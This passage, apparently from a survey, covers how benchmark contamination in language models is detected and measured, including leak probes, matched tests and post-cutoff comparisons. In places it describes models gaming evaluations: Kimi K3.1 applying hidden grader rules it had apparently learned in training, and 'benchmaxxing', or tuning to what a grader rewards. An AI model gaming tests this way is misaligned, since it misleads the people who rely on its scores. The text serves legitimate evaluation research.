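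The rescored average gives no credit for leaked items, including those the model could have solved anyway, so it doesn't estimate what the model would have scored without the leak. ERNIE solved all six of the remaining HumanEval problems, but its score fell from 100% to 3.7% because the leaked ones earned no credit.

A fairer comparison uses ERNIE's accuracy on the items it did not reproduce, which can be calculated from the published figures. On GPQA-Main this was about 50%, against 76% on the items it did reproduce. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test, so ERNIE's lead there seems to have come from the leak. On GSM8K, ERNIE got about 86% of the unreproduced items right, still slightly above the other models' overall scores. On MATH-500, where the probe found no complete match, ERNIE had the highest score of the four. Its last place therefore reflects the penalty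 more than its ability. As with GPT-3's clean and flagged problems, the reproduced and unreproduced items may differ in difficulty, and ERNIE may have trained on items that it did not reproduce.

The leak also matters to people who build on the model. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) offers it as "a clean research baseline" for comparing methods of further training. By "clean", Baidu means that the model has had no such training yet. If a researcher trains it further and its HumanEval score changes, the change may reflect how well it recites the test.

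### Rules that the task never stated

Post-trained models usually stop after their answer, so researchers look for other signs that a model has seen the solution. In tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, a hidden program often checks the result. An agent that states a requirement found only in that program may have learned it in training.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports such a case from a study by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research. They tested two models from the Chinese company Moonshot on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Kimi K3.1 stated hidden rules as if they were its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the testers edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 still applied the old rule, which would be odd if it were merely guessing well.

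*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then repeated the test on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with one attempt per task. A language model judged whether the output stated a hidden rule that appeared neither in the instructions nor in anything the agent had read during the task. During ordinary work, the judge found such a rule on 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and on 1 of 63 for K3. When the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning so that it went on to list its instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 and 6 of 66.

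One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, with no vocal ranges given. K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden program checks. Choirs have conventional ranges, so general musical knowledge could partly explain this. General knowledge is a harder explanation to apply to a second example, a calculation about radioactivity in food. K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction, rejected it by citing a ban that isn't in its instructions, and gave an answer that the hidden program accepts.

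*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so the difference between the two models probably arose in post-training. The training material may have included the hidden files, or the model may have practised on these tasks and learned the rules by seeing which attempts earned a reward. In either case, its success on these tasks is weak evidence that it could handle new ones. It did score much lower on MaxxBench, a set of altered programming tasks, than on the originals.

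### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Unstated rules also led OpenAI to drop SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. Some hidden checks accepted only one way of writing the fix, such as one that imported a function by a name the task description never gives. Others tested for features that the description left out. A capable programmer could easily fail such tasks, so success on them is suspicious. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

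OpenAI then gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, human fix and hidden checks. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the same details out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and people read the transcripts that OpenAI published.

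The three published examples differ in strength:

- Gemini received only the identifier of a task about user names in Django, a web framework. It returned the substance of the task description and the fix, with the exact line numbers. This is strong evidence that the fix was in its training data.
- GPT-5.2 received a phrase saying that the software "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It wrote the exact lines of the fix. A good programmer could guess most of this from the phrase, but not so easily that the fix also covers a missing password.
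- Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But the fix deleted those lines, so they were already in the public code before anyone wrote it. Claude could have learned them from the older version without ever seeing the solution.

OpenAI did not publish how many tasks gave strong results, or how often the method wrongly flags tasks that a model cannot have seen. The audit therefore shows, with varying certainty, that leaks existed in models from all three companies, but not how common they were. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same method found fewer and milder cases and no complete fix. OpenAI has since estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

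### Measuring how probable the text is

A model may have trained on a text without being able to recite it. Other probes therefore use the probability that the model assigns to each token, if the developer makes these probabilities available. Simple or formulaic texts get a high average probability whether or not the model has seen them, so the most obvious measure, the average over the whole text, can mislead.

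Min-K% averages the log probabilities of only the least probable K percent of tokens in a text. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* that the method is based on the idea that an unseen text should contain more very improbable tokens than one from the training data. If a sentence has ten tokens and K is 20, only the two least probable count. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.001, the average of their natural logarithms is about −5.8. If training on the sentence had raised those probabilities to 0.2 and 0.1, the average would be about −2.0. The tester treats any score above a chosen threshold as a sign that the model has seen the text.

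Min-K% did little better than guessing in two studies, cited by Fu and colleagues, that split one large text collection into seen and unseen parts of the same kind. Most attempts at membership inference on single texts also do little better than guessing under such conditions. Min-K% had looked promising in an earlier test that compared Wikipedia articles about events before and after a model's training, but new events bring new names, which are improbable simply because they are new.

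Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, tried to avoid the problem by comparing the model with itself. Their method, CoDeC, works as follows:

1. Measure the average log-probability of a test item's tokens when the model receives the item alone.
2. Put another item from the same test in front of it and measure again.
3. Repeat this for every item. The score is the percentage of items that became less probable.

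If a test is new to the model, seeing an example usually makes the next item more probable, because it shows the style and format. If the model trained on the test, the example adds little and may disrupt its recall. About 100 items give a stable score.

The researchers tested the method on 13 models with known training data. A randomly chosen seen dataset had a higher CoDeC score than a randomly chosen unseen one 99.9% of the time, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. This result may overstate how well CoDeC detects seen data, because the seen datasets were parts of large training collections while the unseen ones were newer benchmarks, news and websites. That objection doesn't apply to a fine-tuning experiment in which the researchers trained four models further on a chosen dataset. The dataset's score rose above 90% every time.

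A high CoDeC score does not prove that the test itself leaked. After training on some MMLU questions, a model also had high scores on MMLU questions it had not seen, and training on altered versions of the questions had a similar effect. CoDeC can therefore help find reworded questions that word-overlap filters miss, but it cannot distinguish training on them from legitimate practice on similar material. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning. They also recommend comparing several models on the same test, because most unseen datasets scored below 20% but some reached 60%.

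### Marker strings

Test makers can prepare for later probes by putting a long random string, often called a canary, in every file. Developers can then remove any file that contains the string before training, and OpenAI advises them to filter strictly. If a file gets through, the model may learn the string along with the test. A string of 32 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that completes it from the first few characters has almost certainly trained on it.

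When the model cannot recite the string, testers can still compare the probability the model assigns to it with the probabilities it assigns to, say, 999 other random strings of the same form. If the model never saw the real string, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the real string gets the highest probability.

A marker string is useful only if it is copied along with the problem. Someone who pastes a problem into a forum will probably omit the string, and so will a program that rewrites the page. A marker can also wrongly suggest that a model has seen the test problems, because the model can learn the string from a page that discusses it but contains none of them.

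### The order test

The published order of a test's items can reveal whether a model trained on the test, even if nobody planted a marker in it. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) bases a statistical test on this order. It assumes that the items are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely to be published. A model that has never seen the test is then no more likely to favour the published order than any other. A model that trained on the file may have learned which item follows which, and so assign the published order a higher probability.

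The basic version has three steps:

1. Join the items in their published order into one text and record its log-probability under the model.
2. Shuffle the items at random m times and record the log-probability of each shuffled text.
3. Count the shuffles that are more probable than the published order. Call this number b.

The result is a p-value:

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the published order, p = 1/100 = 0.01. For a model that never saw the test, the published order is one of 100 random orders, each equally likely to be the most probable. A tester who reports a leak only when p = 0.01 will therefore wrongly flag, on average, 1 in 100 models that never saw the test. Few other probes have a known false-positive rate. The probability that a model never saw the test also depends on how likely a leak was to begin with, so it is not the same as the p-value.

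The test therefore needs a whole set of items, and it can support a claim about a benchmark but not about one theorem. With only three items there are six possible orders, so a model could rank the published order first by chance one time in six. A single solution has no items to shuffle. Shuffling the steps of a proof would not help, because any competent model should rank the logical order highest whether or not it has seen the proof.

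The basic version can never give a p-value below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would require billions of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore divide the published list into blocks of neighbouring items and shuffle only within each block. For block i they compute:

sᵢ = log-probability of the published order − average log-probability of the shuffled orders

A t-test then checks whether the average of these differences is further above zero than block-to-block variation would explain. The test assumes that the items are independent draws from the same source, and its p-values are approximate.

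To see how many times a model must see a test set for the method to detect it, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia and ten test sets, most of them with about 1,000 items. They shuffled each set beforehand, which ensured that the method's assumption held. The method detected all seven sets that appeared 10 or more times in the training data, with p-values below one in a billion, but missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, the fewest copies it could detect was about four.

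Oren and colleagues then tested five models on seven benchmarks. Four were public models, and the fifth was BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers and could not have seen the benchmarks. One of the 35 results was significant, with p = 0.001 for Mistral-7B on the science questions of ARC-Easy. Chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low in about 3% of sets of 35 tests, and they treat the result as borderline.

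The order test assumes that a benchmark's items are in random order, which was evidently not true of 14 of MMLU's 57 files. The test flagged those files for BioMedLM or for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. The assumption may fail if, for example, a benchmark numbers its questions or contains duplicates. The researchers dropped the 14 files and found weak signs of a leak for LLaMA 2 and Mistral in the rest, but the test's guarantee no longer applied. Fu and colleagues doubt that the assumption holds for programming and reasoning tests in general. The test also misses reworded items and is likely to miss copies in a different order.

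### Signals that later training hides

Most models that now solve the hardest problems are reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer and have had extensive post-training. This training can remove the traces that probes detect. Anand tested two models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math models on reasoning from its R1 model. One was made from the 7B model that had completed 54.6% of MATH-500. After correction for predictable endings, each recalled at most 3.4% of the problems at any cut. They may still have benefited from the leaked problems, though Anand notes that the result does not prove this.

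Anand also cites experiments by Han Wang and colleagues, who deliberately leaked test items to models. When they leaked the items during fine-tuning, a short stage of reinforcement learning afterwards hid the leak. This is probably because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than specific wording, so a model can keep a method while losing the text it came from. The detection methods also did hardly better than chance on reasoning models fine-tuned on worked reasoning for the test problems. OpenAI left reasoning models out when it questioned models about SWE-bench Verified.

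A probe's sensitivity, the share of leaks it detects, plays the same role as the success rate s of a web search. Suppose someone puts the chance of a leak at 30% and runs a probe that would detect only 10% of leaks in a reasoning model. If the probe finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 28%.

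## Writing new problems to match an old test

Researchers write new problems in the style of an old public test, give a model both tests and compare the scores. If the tests are equally hard and the model has never seen the new one, a lower score on it suggests that the model had some advantage on the old one. This method needs only scores, so it doesn't rely on the traces that probes detect, which later training can hide.

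The model's score on the new problems is an estimate of what it would have scored on the old ones if it had not been trained on them. The estimate is valid only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones and training on the old problems did not also make the model better at the new ones.

### GSM1k

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a new test to match GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from AI. In one problem, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to know what selling price would give a profit of $24.

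To match GSM8K's difficulty, the researchers estimated how many steps each of its problems takes. They showed each writer three problems with a given number of steps and asked for a new one with the same number. A second person then solved every new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers threw out any problem where the two answers differed. After a final audit, 1,375 of the original 2,108 problems were left. Their answers were slightly larger than GSM8K's, and models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the researchers dropped another 170 problems to make the answer sizes match.

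They then checked the match in three ways:

- Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, and guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k.
- Two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both tests.

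These checks would have detected a large mismatch in difficulty but not a small one. With only 14 people, the difference of 0.29 problems is smaller than its standard error, which is roughly 0.4 if the two averages are independent. The early models solve so few of these problems that a moderate difference in difficulty would hardly affect their scores.

The main results are better evidence that GSM1k is not harder than GSM8K. The models with the largest drops scored 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k, but at every level of ability some models dropped little or not at all. If the new problems were harder, those models should have lost points too. Anthropic's Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k.

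Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both tests. The leading models' developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that didn't do worse on GSM1k, and it seems unlikely that the company filtered the data for that model alone.

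A model can score lower on the new problems than on the old test and still be able to solve problems it hasn't seen. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model more than 25 times its size.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose that a model solves 80% of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set and 74% of the 1,205 in GSM1k. The gap is 6 points. Another set of problems of the same kind would have given slightly different scores, and the standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary for that reason:

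√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,319 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 1,205) ≈ 0.017

The gap is 3.6 times its standard error of about 1.7 points. Its 95% range is about 2.7 to 9.3 points, so chance is a poor explanation. With tests of this size, a single model needs a gap of more than 3 points to stand out, which is one reason to look at whole families of models.

The standard error covers only the chance variation in which problems people wrote. If the new problems were consistently harder and this lowered scores by 3 points, half of the 6-point gap would come from difficulty rather than a leak, and adding more problems would not reveal this.

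### Whether leaks caused the drops

To see whether leaked problems explained the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 means that both measures put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. A correlation this strong would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

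Some models did not fit this pattern. The Llemma models assigned the test a high probability, but their scores barely dropped on the new problems. Their developers published the training data and had found a few GSM8K problems in it, so a small leak seems to have made no difference. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the test a fairly low probability. Its developers trained it with a second model that graded its reasoning step by step, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training revealed information about the correct solutions without the problems themselves being in the data.

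A gap can also arise without a leak. Developers save many versions of a model during training and may release the one with the best benchmark score. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and would score 75% on average. On 1,319 problems, the highest scorer would get about 77% by chance if the versions' errors were unrelated, and those 2 extra points would disappear on a new test.

### GSM8K since 2024

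*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that 5% of GSM8K's problems are faulty. GSM1k is probably cleaner, because its makers threw out every problem on which two people disagreed. This difference could hide a leak in a strong model's scores. If 5% of GSM8K's reference answers were wrong and 1% of GSM1k's, a model that solved every problem correctly would score 95% on GSM8K and 99% on GSM1k. A leak that raised its GSM8K score by 4 points would make the two scores equal.

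GSM8K has also continued to leak. ERNIE-5.5-Flash, a Baidu base model, wrote out 80% of the GSM8K test questions with their answers. The output that *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* prints also includes worked solutions.

GSM1k can't stay new forever. To test other companies' models, the researchers had to send its problems through those companies' servers, so they held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025. Once a matched test is public, later models may have seen its solutions, as with the test it was meant to check.

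### Correcting for unequal difficulty

Sometimes a new version of a test is harder on purpose. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a programming benchmark with stricter grading and larger tasks than the previous version. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. All six models compared scored lower on the new version, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, which took it from third place to last. SWE-2's developers may have tuned it to the older tasks, or it may be worse at larger ones. Subtracting the same allowance for difficulty from every model's drop would not show which explanation is right.

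Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, estimate the allowance from other models. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a set of reference models, and a second test to compare with the old one.
2. Give both tests to the reference models.
3. Rank the reference models' scores on each test separately, pair the lowest with the lowest, the next with the next and so on, and draw a smooth curve through the pairs. The curve converts a score on the second test into the score to expect on the old one.
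4. Give both tests to the suspect model and compare its score on the old test with the expected one.

If H is the curve, the estimated advantage is:

δ = score on the old test − H(score on the second test)

To find out how uncertain δ is, the program repeats the calculation many times with random selections of the reference models and the problems.

In the researchers' illustration, two models both score 72% on the old test. One of them scores 60% on the second test. Reference models with that second-test score get only about 37% on the old test, so δ is 35 points. Simply subtracting 60% from 72% would give an advantage of just 12 points, because it doesn't account for the old test being harder. The other model's score on the second test predicts about 68% on the old test. The difference is 4 points with an uncertainty of 5, so there is no evidence that this model had an advantage on the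 old test.

What δ means depends on the second test:

| Second test | What a large δ suggests |
|---|---|
| The old problems in other words | The model depends on the original wording. |
| New problems in the same style | The model has an advantage on those particular problems. |
| A different test of the same skill | The model is good at this benchmark but not at the wider skill. |

The researchers tested ConStat by deliberately training two small models on test problems in many ways, which produced 61 usable versions. Using new problems in the same style, ConStat detected 60 of the 61 (98%). The best of the older methods, which look for signs of memorized text, detected 71%, even though the researchers had tuned it on problems known to be clean. The one version ConStat missed had gained only about 5 points from training on the test problems. ConStat's estimates of these gains were also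 close to the true values, which the researchers measured by training on half of each test and comparing scores on the two halves.

Reworded problems were less reliable, exposing 89% of the 46 model versions trained on the original text. On GSM8K, they missed exactly the versions trained on rewordings or trained on the leaked problems only once. Dekoninck and colleagues consider those cases more likely in practice.

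They then tested released models on new problems written by GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral-7B scored 39% on GSM8K, about 8 points more than expected. GSM1k, whose problems were written by people, had also pointed to Mistral's models, so the two results support each other. Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, had an advantage of about 6 points on both a science test and HellaSwag. Three small models from the top of a public leaderboard had advantages of about 9 points on GSM8K. The leaderboard listed thousands of models, so some may have ranked at the top partly because of luck or repeated selection on the same tests.

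The method has two limits. It measures an advantage over the reference models, so it can't detect a leak that helped all of them equally. The researchers test each reference model against the others, but this can only reveal a model that differs from the rest. The method also assumes that one curve fits every model. Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than predicted from its score on MathQA, a different mathematics test. The researchers suspect that the tests' formats caused the gap, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning and MathQA required it to choose an option immediately. Phi-2 is a small model whose training focused on reasoning, so its score probably dropped more than other models' scores when it couldn't write out its reasoning.

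### Altering the old problems

Researchers can alter the old test instead of writing a new one. In the domino exercise, they might make the board nine squares wide instead of eight. The answer is then 55, and a model that had only memorized "34" would fail. The new version is hardly any harder, because it needs just one more addition. A board 30 squares wide would also catch the memorized answer, but the count is 1,346,269, and a model that had never seen the original could make a mistake while working it out. Neither change would catch a model that had learned the method from the teacher's page.

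Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which Srivastava and colleagues automated such changes by turning test problems into small programs that produce new numbers every time. The results suggested that many problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, had leaked into the training data of even leading models. The method gives an endless supply of problems, but they are all variations on the old ones, and the new numbers can be harder to work with than the originals.

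MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released in October 2026, applies the idea to programming. It changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the solutions and checks to match. DeepSWE has 113 tasks for open-source projects, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. Its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so a model could not have learned them from the projects' code.

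*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models:

| Tasks solved | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Altered version | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

The models had four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one. With 89 tasks, each drop in score would have a standard error of 6 to 7 points if the two versions were unrelated tests. The actual standard error is probably smaller because each altered task is paired with its original.

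The study suggests that the models may have adapted too closely to the benchmark. An agent that has practised on the original task might overlook a change because it expects the familiar version. But an extra requirement also gives the agent one more thing to get wrong. If the changes caused failures in 18% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the two scores would fall to about 62% and 69%, almost exactly the actual results. Added difficulty alone could therefore explain the drops, though they don't rule out the study's explanation.

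Researchers could separate the two explanations with a control group, by giving both versions to models trained before DeepSWE appeared or to programmers who had seen neither. They could also write pairs of new tasks, one with this kind of change and one without. If scores fell by 13 points in these tests too, familiarity with DeepSWE could not be the reason.

### Three tests of MMLU

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) combined a web search, rewording and a completion probe on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

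For the web search, the audit took nine questions from each of the 57 subjects, 513 in all. It flagged 13.8% of them, counting a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five search results along with the correct answer. The audit also estimated, but did not measure, how much the leaks raised scores. It arrived at about 4 points by multiplying the models' accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4.

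For the rewording test, GPT-4o rewrote 100 other questions in two ways. One version used different words, and the other also replaced important names with descriptions, so the model being tested had to work out who or what the question was about. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
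| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| Average | 61.5 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Llama and Qwen lost about 14 points in both versions, possibly because they relied on familiar wording. But replacing a name with a description adds a step, which makes those questions harder for anyone. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes, and no one new to the questions answered both versions as a control. GPT-4o improved by 9 points on its own rewordings. Dekoninck and colleagues had warned that a model probably finds the problems it writes easier than other models do.

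DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing and far too low for a model that solves competition mathematics. The most likely explanation is a scoring fault, because R1 is a reasoning model and a program designed for short replies could easily misread its output. The averages are also inconsistent. A breakdown by subject gives an original accuracy of 66.0%, not 61.5%, which would make the drop for the versions with replaced names 11.5 points instead of 7.0.

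Reddy and Karmakar argue that the methods support each other's results because the largest drops were in law and ethics, where many questions were online. But those drops were in Professional Law and Moral Scenarios, neither of which is among the 15 subjects with the most flagged questions. The audit relies instead on related subjects such as philosophy, where the search flagged six of nine questions.

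For the completion probe, the researchers hid one of the wrong answers and asked the model to restore it. In a separate test, they blanked out one word of the question. They flagged a question if the model produced at least half the words of the missing answer or exactly the missing word. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions. The audit compares this with the near-zero rate expected from picking words at random, which is unfair because language models can often fill a gap in a sentence they have never seen. DeepSeek-R1's result again looks like a scoring problem. The model never restored a missing word or answer exactly, yet it matched at least half the words of the missing answer 77% of the time, as a long piece of reasoning might do by accident.

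A fair baseline requires questions that are new to the model. Islam and colleagues had AI models write 1,854 new multiple-choice questions from textbooks on machine learning and finance, then asked three leading models to guess a hidden wrong answer. The models sometimes succeeded, but far less often than on three older tests. The researchers think some sets of answers follow a pattern that lets a model guess the missing one. Two of the three models had also helped write or check the new questions, which might have given them an advantage, so the low success rates are more convincing. The older tests may still have more predictable answers, so leaks may not explain the whole difference.

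### When the advantage carries over

A matched test can also miss an advantage completely. Training on an old test may teach a model things that help with any problem of the same type, and its score on the new test then rises as well. If the two tests are equally hard, the relation is:

exposure effect = gap between old and new scores + gain on the new test from training on the old one

Without the leak, the model that scored 80% on the old test and 74% on the new one might have scored 74% on both. The exposure effect would then be 6 points, the same as the gap. If it would have scored 60% on both, the effect would be 20 points, but the gap would still be only 6. If training had raised both scores to 80%, there would be no gap. This nearly happened with Spiesberger and colleagues' murder mysteries, where scores rose by about 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves.

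Developers can produce the same result without using any test problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses the term benchmaxxing for generating problems similar to a benchmark's, tuning the model to the expected answer format, or working out what the grader rewards. The paper expects models tuned this way to score lower on fresh versions of the test. That will often be true, but training a model on thousands of generated school arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K also prepares it for GSM1k, a fresh version of that test, so its score may not drop.

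Whether this counts as an unfair advantage depends on what the score is supposed to mean. Practising school arithmetic is a legitimate way to improve on GSM8K if the test is meant to measure school arithmetic, but the score is misleading if people read it as a measure of general mathematical reasoning. Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as a score that does not carry over to other tests, so by their definition a gain that carries over everywhere is an improvement. That definition does not address whether a model could have solved a problem without having seen the solution.

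Testing the model on a different benchmark of the same skill can show how far the gain extends. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites work by Shibaev and colleagues in which tuning a model on one programming benchmark helped only a little on others. But the more the two benchmarks differ, the harder it is to match their difficulty, and as with Phi-2, the second benchmark's format may lower a model's score.

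## Using problems published after the training cutoff

Contest organisers, puzzle sites and journals regularly publish new problems, so researchers don't always have to write their own. They can take a series of problems with known publication dates, split it at a model's training cutoff and compare the model's scores on the two parts. If the cutoff is accurate, the model cannot have trained on the published solutions to the later problems. A sharp fall in its score at the cutoff suggests it had an advantage on the earlier ones. But unlike the problems in a matched test, the later problems were not written to be as difficult as the earlier ones, so researchers have to correct for any difference.

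### Programming contests and GPT-4

In an early test in March 2023, Horace He gave GPT-4 20 Codeforces problems, and it solved all 10 of the old ones and none of the 10 recent ones. If the 10 successes had fallen at random among the 20 problems, the chance of all of them being old problems would have been about 1 in 185,000. This rules out luck, but not the possibility that the recent problems were harder.

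In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with a training cutoff of September 2021, on thousands of problems. The problems came from Codeforces, from 2010 to 2023, and from Project Euler, a site whose mathematical puzzles usually require a computer program. For each problem, they counted how often its name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, as a rough measure of how many solutions were publicly available. They then used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed, to see whether this count predicted success among problems with the same difficulty rating.

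The results are odds ratios. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the odds ratio is the factor by which those odds change with each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the GitHub count. A ratio of 1 means the odds don't change with the count.

| Site and model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, GPT-4 | 1.045 | 1.000 |
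| Codeforces, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.025 | 1.014 (may be chance) |
| Project Euler, GPT-4 | 1.478 | No problems solved |
| Project Euler, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.277 (may be chance) | No problems solved |

For a problem that GPT-4 had a 50% chance of getting right, an odds ratio of 1.045 raises the chance to about 51%, and an odds ratio of 1.478 raises it to about 60%. The Codeforces effect is therefore small, but it disappears after the cutoff, and contamination explains that change more naturally than problem difficulty does. If widely copied problems were easier in some way that the ratings miss, they should have remained easier after the cutoff. The GitHub count did not predict whether the models could reproduce a problem's title, so a recall test based on titles would not have shown this pattern.

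The Project Euler result is harder to interpret. Neither model solved any of the 72 problems from after the cutoff, so there was no variation in the results for the regression to explain. The models also had to state the answer without running a program, which makes it more likely that they recalled at least some of the earlier answers.

LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark from 2024, made such comparisons routine. It collects problems from contest sites and records when each one appeared, so a tester can score a model on only the problems published after its training cutoff.

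### Correcting for harder problems

Suppose a model scores 80% on problems published before its training cutoff and 50% on problems published after it. Contamination could have caused the 30-point drop, but so could the later problems being harder. An older model whose cutoff precedes both sets can help separate the two explanations, because it trained on neither set.

| Model | Earlier problems | Later problems | Drop in points |
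|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| Older model | 40% | 35% | 5 |

The older model's drop reflects difficulty or chance. If the later problems cost the newer model the same 5 points, difficulty leaves this much unexplained:

(80 − 50) − (40 − 35) = 25 points

Economists call this a difference in differences. It assumes that, without contamination, both models would have lost the same number of points, which is a strong assumption when their abilities differ so much. If they would instead have lost the same fraction of their scores, the newer model would have dropped by 10 points, leaving 20 points of its drop unexplained.

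The assumption can also fail completely. Suppose the problems are easy, medium or hard, and the older model can solve only the easy ones while the newer model can also solve the medium ones.

| Grade | Share of earlier problems | Share of later problems | Solved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 35% | Both models |
| Medium | 40% | 15% | Newer model only |
| Hard | 20% | 50% | Neither |

The older model then scores 40% and 35%, and the newer one 80% and 50%, as before. Yet neither has seen a solution, and difficulty explains the whole drop. The older model's scores cannot reveal the change in difficulty because it fails the medium and hard problems alike. A better comparison model would be about as strong as the newer one but have an earlier cutoff. Such models are rare, since newer models are usually stronger. The next best choice is several older models of different abilities. ConStat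 uses the same idea when it draws a curve through its reference models' scores.

The correction also adds noise, because it combines four scores. If the four scores varied independently, the 25-point result would have a standard error of about 17 points with 30 problems in each set, so chance could easily explain it. With 300 problems in each set, the standard error would be about 5 points. Giving both models the same problems removes some of this noise, but contests have few problems.

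### Mathematics contests since 2025

MathArena, a project led by researchers at ETH Zurich, tests models on problems from mathematics contests within hours or days of the event. The project's paper, *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), compares models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American school contests, the AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

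Balunovic and colleagues used human contestants' scores to correct for differences in difficulty between years. Suppose the top tenth of contestants scored at least 60% in 2024 and at least 50% in 2025. A model that scored 50% on the 2025 problems should then have scored about 60% on the 2024 ones. On the 2024 AIME, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than this method predicted. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller for HMMT, which the researchers think is less likely to be in training data because it is less prominent.

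The HMMT result makes it harder to argue that the 2025 contests were harder for models than for people. But different things are hard for models and for people. On average, the models solved 69% of the 2025 number theory problems and 49% of the combinatorics problems, so a change in the mix of topics could change models' scores without changing people's. An AIME year also has only 30 problems, so for a model that solves about half of them, the difference between two years can have a standard error of up to 13 percentage points. An excess of 10 points is therefore weak evidence about any one model, though 40 points is hard to attribute to chance. Some of the excess may also come from developers choosing model versions that did well on the 2024 AIME, which Balunovic and colleagues also count as contamination.

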